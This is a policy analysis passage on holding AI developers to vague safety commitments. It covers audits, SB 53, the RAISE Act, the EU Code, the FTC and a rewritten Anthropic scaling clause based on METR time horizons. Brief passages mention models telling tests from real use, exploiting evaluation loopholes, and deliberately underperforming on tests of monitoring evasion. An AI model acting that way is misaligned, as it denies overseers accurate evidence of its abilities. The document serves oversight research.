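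It is also difficult to get reliable evidence of how a model behaves. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had increasingly learned to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Financial auditors don't have this problem when they count stock in a warehouse. An AI auditor may need the company's internal records of how a model behaves in ordinary work, as well as test scores. This work takes technical skills that accounting firms often lack, while technical evaluators may have little experience of auditing a company's controls. Desai thinks it needs both kinds of expertise, and cites a joint service from the AICPA and the certification body AIUC that combines a standard audit of controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

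### Publishing enough for outsiders to check

Audits are expensive, and most readers will never commission one. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a cheaper aid in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for how companies report chemical and biological tests in system cards. They developed it with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and included a three-page template. It covers six subjects:

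- how the test relates to a particular threat;
- what the test contains and how the developer graded it;
- which version of the model the developer tested, and what it did to bring out the model's full ability;
- how well the model performed, with the margin of error;
- how well people or other comparison groups performed;
- how the results led to the developer's conclusion, including what results would have changed it.

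The last item deals most directly with qualifiers. Suppose a developer reports that a model scored 62% on a biology test and concludes that it gives no "meaningful" help to novices. A reader can't tell whether 75% would have led to the same conclusion. If the developer had written beforehand that it would treat any score above 60% as a warning, the reader could immediately see that the conclusion conflicts with the developer's own threshold.

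By this standard, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 does well on human comparisons because it ranks the model against specialists. It does less well on the last item because it has no rule for combining the results.

STREAM gives outsiders more of the evidence but does not define how much help is too much. It is also voluntary, and readers have to trust that the developer ran the tests as described. Auditors could check this without deciding what "meaningful" means, so auditing would complement STREAM.

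### California and New York

Governments can demand evidence and punish a company that breaks its commitments, but several new laws rely on the companies' own wording. Williams and Freund observe that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A state that requires a company to follow its own framework may therefore have to enforce qualifiers that the company wrote.

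California's SB 53 does define "catastrophic risk" with numbers. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without "meaningful" human oversight;
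- escaping the control of its developer or user.

These numbers define only the size of the harm. The law applies to a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to it. Killing 60 people would exceed the threshold of 50, but the statute does not specify whether a 1 in 100 chance of that is material, or a 1 in 10 million chance. People can count the deaths and damage after an incident, but a safety policy is supposed to work before one, when they still have to judge the probability.

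A footnote to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy declines to use SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk". The policy uses the term in its "plain meaning", giving existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples, and Anthropic handles legal definitions in separate compliance documents. An accident that killed 60 people could therefore count as a catastrophe under California law but not under the policy. Anthropic reasonably wants the policy to concentrate on the worst dangers, but readers now have to find out which document the state can enforce. If Anthropic's official framework under SB 53 is a separate document, breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy might not by itself violate that part of the law.

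SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their management of it, and bars large ones from making such statements about compliance with their frameworks. The ban could apply to a system card or a blog post as well as the framework, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The vaguer the commitment, the more interpretations of it are reasonable. OpenAI might have relied on this exemption in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because the text gave some support to its reading.

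SB 53 also requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. xAI's removal of its numerical limits looks like such a change, though xAI may have published its reasons outside the framework. The law protects employees who assess safety risks if they report violations or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under the law, and without these reports the office may not know where to look.

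The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have judged the release itself, much as courts decide whether a driver was careless. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the Act close to California's law. The final version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, mostly requires companies to publish a safety framework and follow it.

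New York added a specialist office within its financial regulator that will oversee large developers and judge their compliance. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An office that reads every framework could notice that one company treats a 5-point gain as meaningful while another ignores a 15-point gain. That would be harder for an Attorney General who looks at one complaint at a time.

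### The European Union

Developers can follow the Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter, from July 2025, deals with qualifiers more directly. Companies that sign it agree to define "measurable" tiers of model capability for each major risk, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, the company can use other criteria but has to justify them.

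"Measurable" is open to interpretation. OpenAI signed the Code, yet its governance framework still uses "meaningful counterfactual assistance". OpenAI could argue that the tests behind the phrase make it measurable, but the company does not make the final judgment. The European Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give the EU more ways to test a vague claim than California or New York has, at least on paper.

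Under the Code, a company should also use independent outside evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. An outsider can check the dates of the call, but a company could still set conditions that few evaluators would accept.

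In separate guidelines, the Commission set a numerical threshold for another qualifier, "significant change". A firm that modifies somebody else's model takes on the duties of a developer if it causes a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or risk. The indicative threshold is one third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a modification that used more than 2 × 10²⁵ would count. When the firm can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed legal threshold instead. For the most capable class of models, that legal threshold is 10²⁵, and a third of it is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

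Computation is easy to measure, so most firms that make small adjustments to a model will know immediately that they are exempt. But it is a poor guide to danger. A firm could remove a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the original computation and stay far below the threshold, even though the risk might change greatly. The Commission calls the figure indicative, which leaves some room to treat such a case differently. Like the 5% rule of thumb in accounting, the figure works better as a first check than as the final decision.

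### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without a new AI law because it already polices deceptive claims to consumers. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations of consumer protection law (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

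Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is unlawful if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and if it is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. Materiality here therefore depends on yet another group's choices. A business might choose a chatbot because its developer promises "robust" safeguards, even if the same promise would not affect the developer's share price. But the test still leaves out people who never use the product, such as someone who might die in an attack planned with a chatbot's help, because it considers only consumers' choices.

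The FTC can obtain the internal evidence that critics of OpenAI lacked, and it does not have to find an investor who lost money. If a company falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor under the White House accord, the agency could treat the announcement as deceptive even though the accord is voluntary. A bare promise of "robust internal controls" would be harder to challenge, because the company could call it puffery. The agency often settles its cases, and a settlement could require better safeguards without anyone ruling on whether the old ones were robust.

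### Evaluators inside the company

Several proposals would give outsiders much closer access than an annual audit. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. Dario Amodei has called for "employee-like access" for teams that check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Such evaluators could see test results as they arrived and might notice if staff redefined "significant" after an inconvenient score.

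Even when an evaluator has close access to a company, the public may be unable to check the verdict. METR's public report on Anthropic, for example, leaves out most of its best evidence. Readers of such a report have to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which is an improvement if the evaluator is independent and competent, but they still can't examine the reasoning themselves.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants standards for measurement, a way to tell the right outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the evaluators find. The White House accord partly covers the duty to fix problems, since the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes them, but it does not require the company to delay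 a release until then.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the securities industry regulates stockbrokers under government supervision. It could apply one meaning of "significant" to every member and build up a record of decisions, as a court does. Elon Musk has suggested that rival developers test one another's models before release. Rivals have expertise that most auditors lack, but each would have a commercial reason to fail a competitor's model. They might also be lenient with one another, since each would need the others' approval for its own next release.

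## One clause rewritten as an auditable test

An outside judge still needs wording definite enough to rule on. A short promise in section 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how much work it takes to write such wording. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. It promises that if, between reports, it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, it will publish an analysis of that model's risks. These risks are chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

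Anthropic revised its approach to these extra analyses in version 3.3 (May 2026). The changelog for version 3.4 lists five changes, none of them to this promise. Version 3.4 appears to be the latest as of early December.

This is a good clause to practise on because the stakes are fairly low. A company that misread it would publish an analysis a few months late. The test can be strict, because a false alarm would lead Anthropic to write an unnecessary document but would not stop a launch.

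### What the clause leaves open

"Significantly" is vague. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased model it called Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). A reader can't tell whether that improvement would also count as significant. "More capable" is ambiguous, since it could mean overall or in any one of the three risk areas. The decision is also discretionary, because Anthropic makes it.

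A less obvious problem with the comparison is that models can improve greatly over many releases without any one of them being significantly more capable than its predecessor. Under the clause, an earlier system card counts as a public analysis. Anthropic publishes a card with each new model, so each release can become part of the baseline for the next. Anthropic's September card for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, puts the model's AI research abilities "at or slightly above" those of Mythos 5.1.

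The cards are at least public, but they can accurately describe each step as modest even if nobody totals the steps until the next Risk Report.

Unreleased models can also raise the threshold for requiring a new analysis. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2. If Anthropic later released a model slightly weaker than Model 2 but far stronger than anything the public had used, the clause would apparently not require a new analysis.

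### Time horizons as a measure

One candidate for measuring "more capable" is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve, which in simplified form is:

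chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b × log t − a))

Here t is the time a person needs, a reflects the model's ability, and b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the chance of success is one half, so b × log t = a. A model with a 20-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person, new to the project, 20 hours. The model itself may not work for 20 hours.

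Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The uncertainty was already large in the spring. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had to estimate how long a person would take. METR considers any figure above 16 hours on the older task set unreliable.

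Comparing two models on the same tasks avoids some of this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles both models' horizons leaves the ratio between them unchanged. But when METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20% and earlier models' fell by less, so the ratio between them changed.

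The same ratio can also mean different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that there is no scale on which equal steps always mean equal gains in ability.

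The tasks also don't resemble most real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI found in its internal work. This matters a great deal for forecasts, but less for a clause that only determines when somebody should write a new analysis.

### Building the new clause

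The rewrite below is the author's illustration, and neither Anthropic nor METR has proposed it.

The rewritten clause needs more than one measure. Time horizons suit automated research reasonably well, but METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the clause adds a test of harmless biology problems. Pretraining loss would be a poor substitute for either. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's December post. Kaplan recommends combining several measures.

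The baseline has to stay fixed between Risk Reports. Anthropic did something similar when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, promising sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". "Clearly" is another qualifier, but publishing a new system card could not change the baseline. The rewrite uses the best score of any publicly deployed model in the latest Risk Report, which excludes unreleased models like Model 2.

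The rewrite requires an extra analysis when the time horizon doubles. At November's rate, horizons grow about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six, so Anthropic would rarely need an extra analysis if it reported every three months, but usually would if it waited six. A fourfold increase would take 7.2 months, so ordinary progress would never reach that threshold before the next report. A factor of two therefore suits the reporting schedule, though nobody knows how much more dangerous a model becomes when its horizon doubles. In biology, the rewrite requires an analysis if the success rate rises by 10 percentage points or doubles, so that a jump from 1% to 9% also counts.

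Because the comparison point is fixed, small increases add up automatically, much as they do under the netting rules for factory emissions. Similarly, under Anthropic's 2024 policy, six months of "accumulated" improvements made after the main training run could trigger a new assessment.

Someone outside Anthropic should run the tests. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to give them access comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would also need the old model. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

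The evaluator must also be able to publish the scores. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and readers couldn't check a ratio if the company redacted both of the numbers in it.

Finally, the evaluator can make a reasoned exception in either direction, as accountants can with their 5% presumption. The whole clause might read:

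> Before Anthropic publicly deploys a model, an outside evaluator approved by the Long-Term Benefit Trust will test it with the tools that customers will receive. For each test, the reference score is the best score of any publicly deployed model covered by the latest Risk Report or by a later analysis under this clause. Coverage in another system card does not count. Anthropic will keep the reference models available for testing. Anthropic will publish a risk analysis by the day of deployment if any of these conditions applies: (a) the evaluator's best estimate of the new model's 50% time horizon is at least twice the reference score, using the same tasks for both models; (b) the new model's success rate on the evaluator's unpublished biology problems is at least 10 percentage points above the reference score, or at least double it; or (c) the evaluator cannot reliably make one of these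 comparisons. The analysis will explain how the new model changes each conclusion in the latest Risk Report. The evaluator will publish the scores for both models. If it publishes its reasons before deployment, it may require an analysis when no condition applies or waive one when a condition does.

The rewritten clause is several times longer than the original. Most of the extra words specify the comparison and the evidence, and only (a) and (b) contain an amount. Unless the result depends on the exceptions or the word "reliably" in (c), two auditors with the same scores should reach the same answer, which is most of what suitable criteria require.

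### Three invented releases

Suppose the best public model in the latest Risk Report has a horizon of 20 hours and solves 30% of the biology problems. Anthropic could then release new models in three different ways:

| Release | Time horizon | Biology problems solved | Current clause | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large jump | 80 hours | 35% | Analysis, on almost any reading | Analysis, because the horizon is 4 times as long |
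| Four steps of 1.3 times each | 26, 34, 44, then 57 hours | 31% to 34% | Possibly no analysis | Analysis at the third step, when the horizon is 2.2 times as long |
| A gain in biology only | 20 hours | 45% | Depends on the meaning of "more capable" | Analysis, because the success rate is 15 points higher |

The new wording changes little for the large jump, since hardly anyone would deny that a fourfold increase is significant. The evaluator might struggle to confirm an 80-hour horizon, which is well beyond the longest that METR reported in November. But Anthropic would then have to provide an analysis under (c), so the clause would still apply to a model that was too capable to measure.

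The original clause and the rewrite differ most on the four small steps. Together the steps make the horizon about 2.9 times as long (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3), but each model's horizon is only 1.3 times that of a model that already has a system card. Under the rewrite, Anthropic would have to provide an analysis for the third model, which would then become the new reference. The fourth model's horizon is only 1.3 times the third's, so Anthropic would not have to provide another.

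At November's rate of progress, the third model would arrive after about four months and the fourth after five and a half. If the next Risk Report came at six months, readers would get the analysis only about two months earlier.

A fairly small measurement error could also change which release required the analysis. If the estimated ratio were 20% too low, the third model would appear to be 1.8 times ahead and would pass without an analysis, but the fourth would appear to be 2.3 times ahead. Adding up the steps makes the clause more tolerant of such errors than testing each 1.3-fold step on its own, which would mostly measure noise. With the steps added up, the error delays the analysis by one release instead of preventing it.

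The evaluator could easily overlook the biology model if the clause relied on time horizons alone. If the extra test contained only written problems, the evaluator could still miss a model that had become much better at coaching beginners through hands-on laboratory work. Somebody would then have to notice the improvement and use the exception.

### What the rewrite misses and how to game it

Neither test measures whether a model has become better at hiding its intentions, although misalignment is one of the three risks in the original clause. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to include the ability to evade monitoring among its measures of progress. An evaluator could add a test for this ability, but a model that has it might deliberately do badly on the test.

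The rewrite might also miss improvements in research judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A new model that suddenly became good at this would matter a great deal for automated research, but its time horizon on tasks with checkable answers might hardly change.

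A company could game any of these scores. For example, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Its pretraining loss would make it look weaker than it was, because it would predict ordinary text badly.

A company that wanted to avoid an analysis under the rewritten clause could inflate the reference model's time horizon, which would raise the score that later models had to double. The usual worry is instead that a company will inflate a new model's score. *How to game the METR plot* points out that descriptions of many of METR's tasks are public, and suggests training on cybersecurity contests to do well on them. A company could train the reference model this way before the Risk Report. Secret tasks would make this harder,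 and an evaluator who suspected it could require an analysis anyway.

A company could also release a model with limited tools, pass the test, and add better tools a month later. The clause applies only when Anthropic deploys a model, so upgrading the surrounding software would not trigger it. Requiring a new test after every software update would be impractical. The evaluator could instead repeat the test when the tools changed a lot, but that rule would again depend on a qualifier, "a lot".

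The simplest way for Anthropic to avoid the clause is to keep the model internal. A separate promise covers models used only internally when Anthropic determines that their risks "significantly exceed" those it has already analysed in public. That promise would need rewriting too, which would be harder because risk is more difficult to measure than ability.
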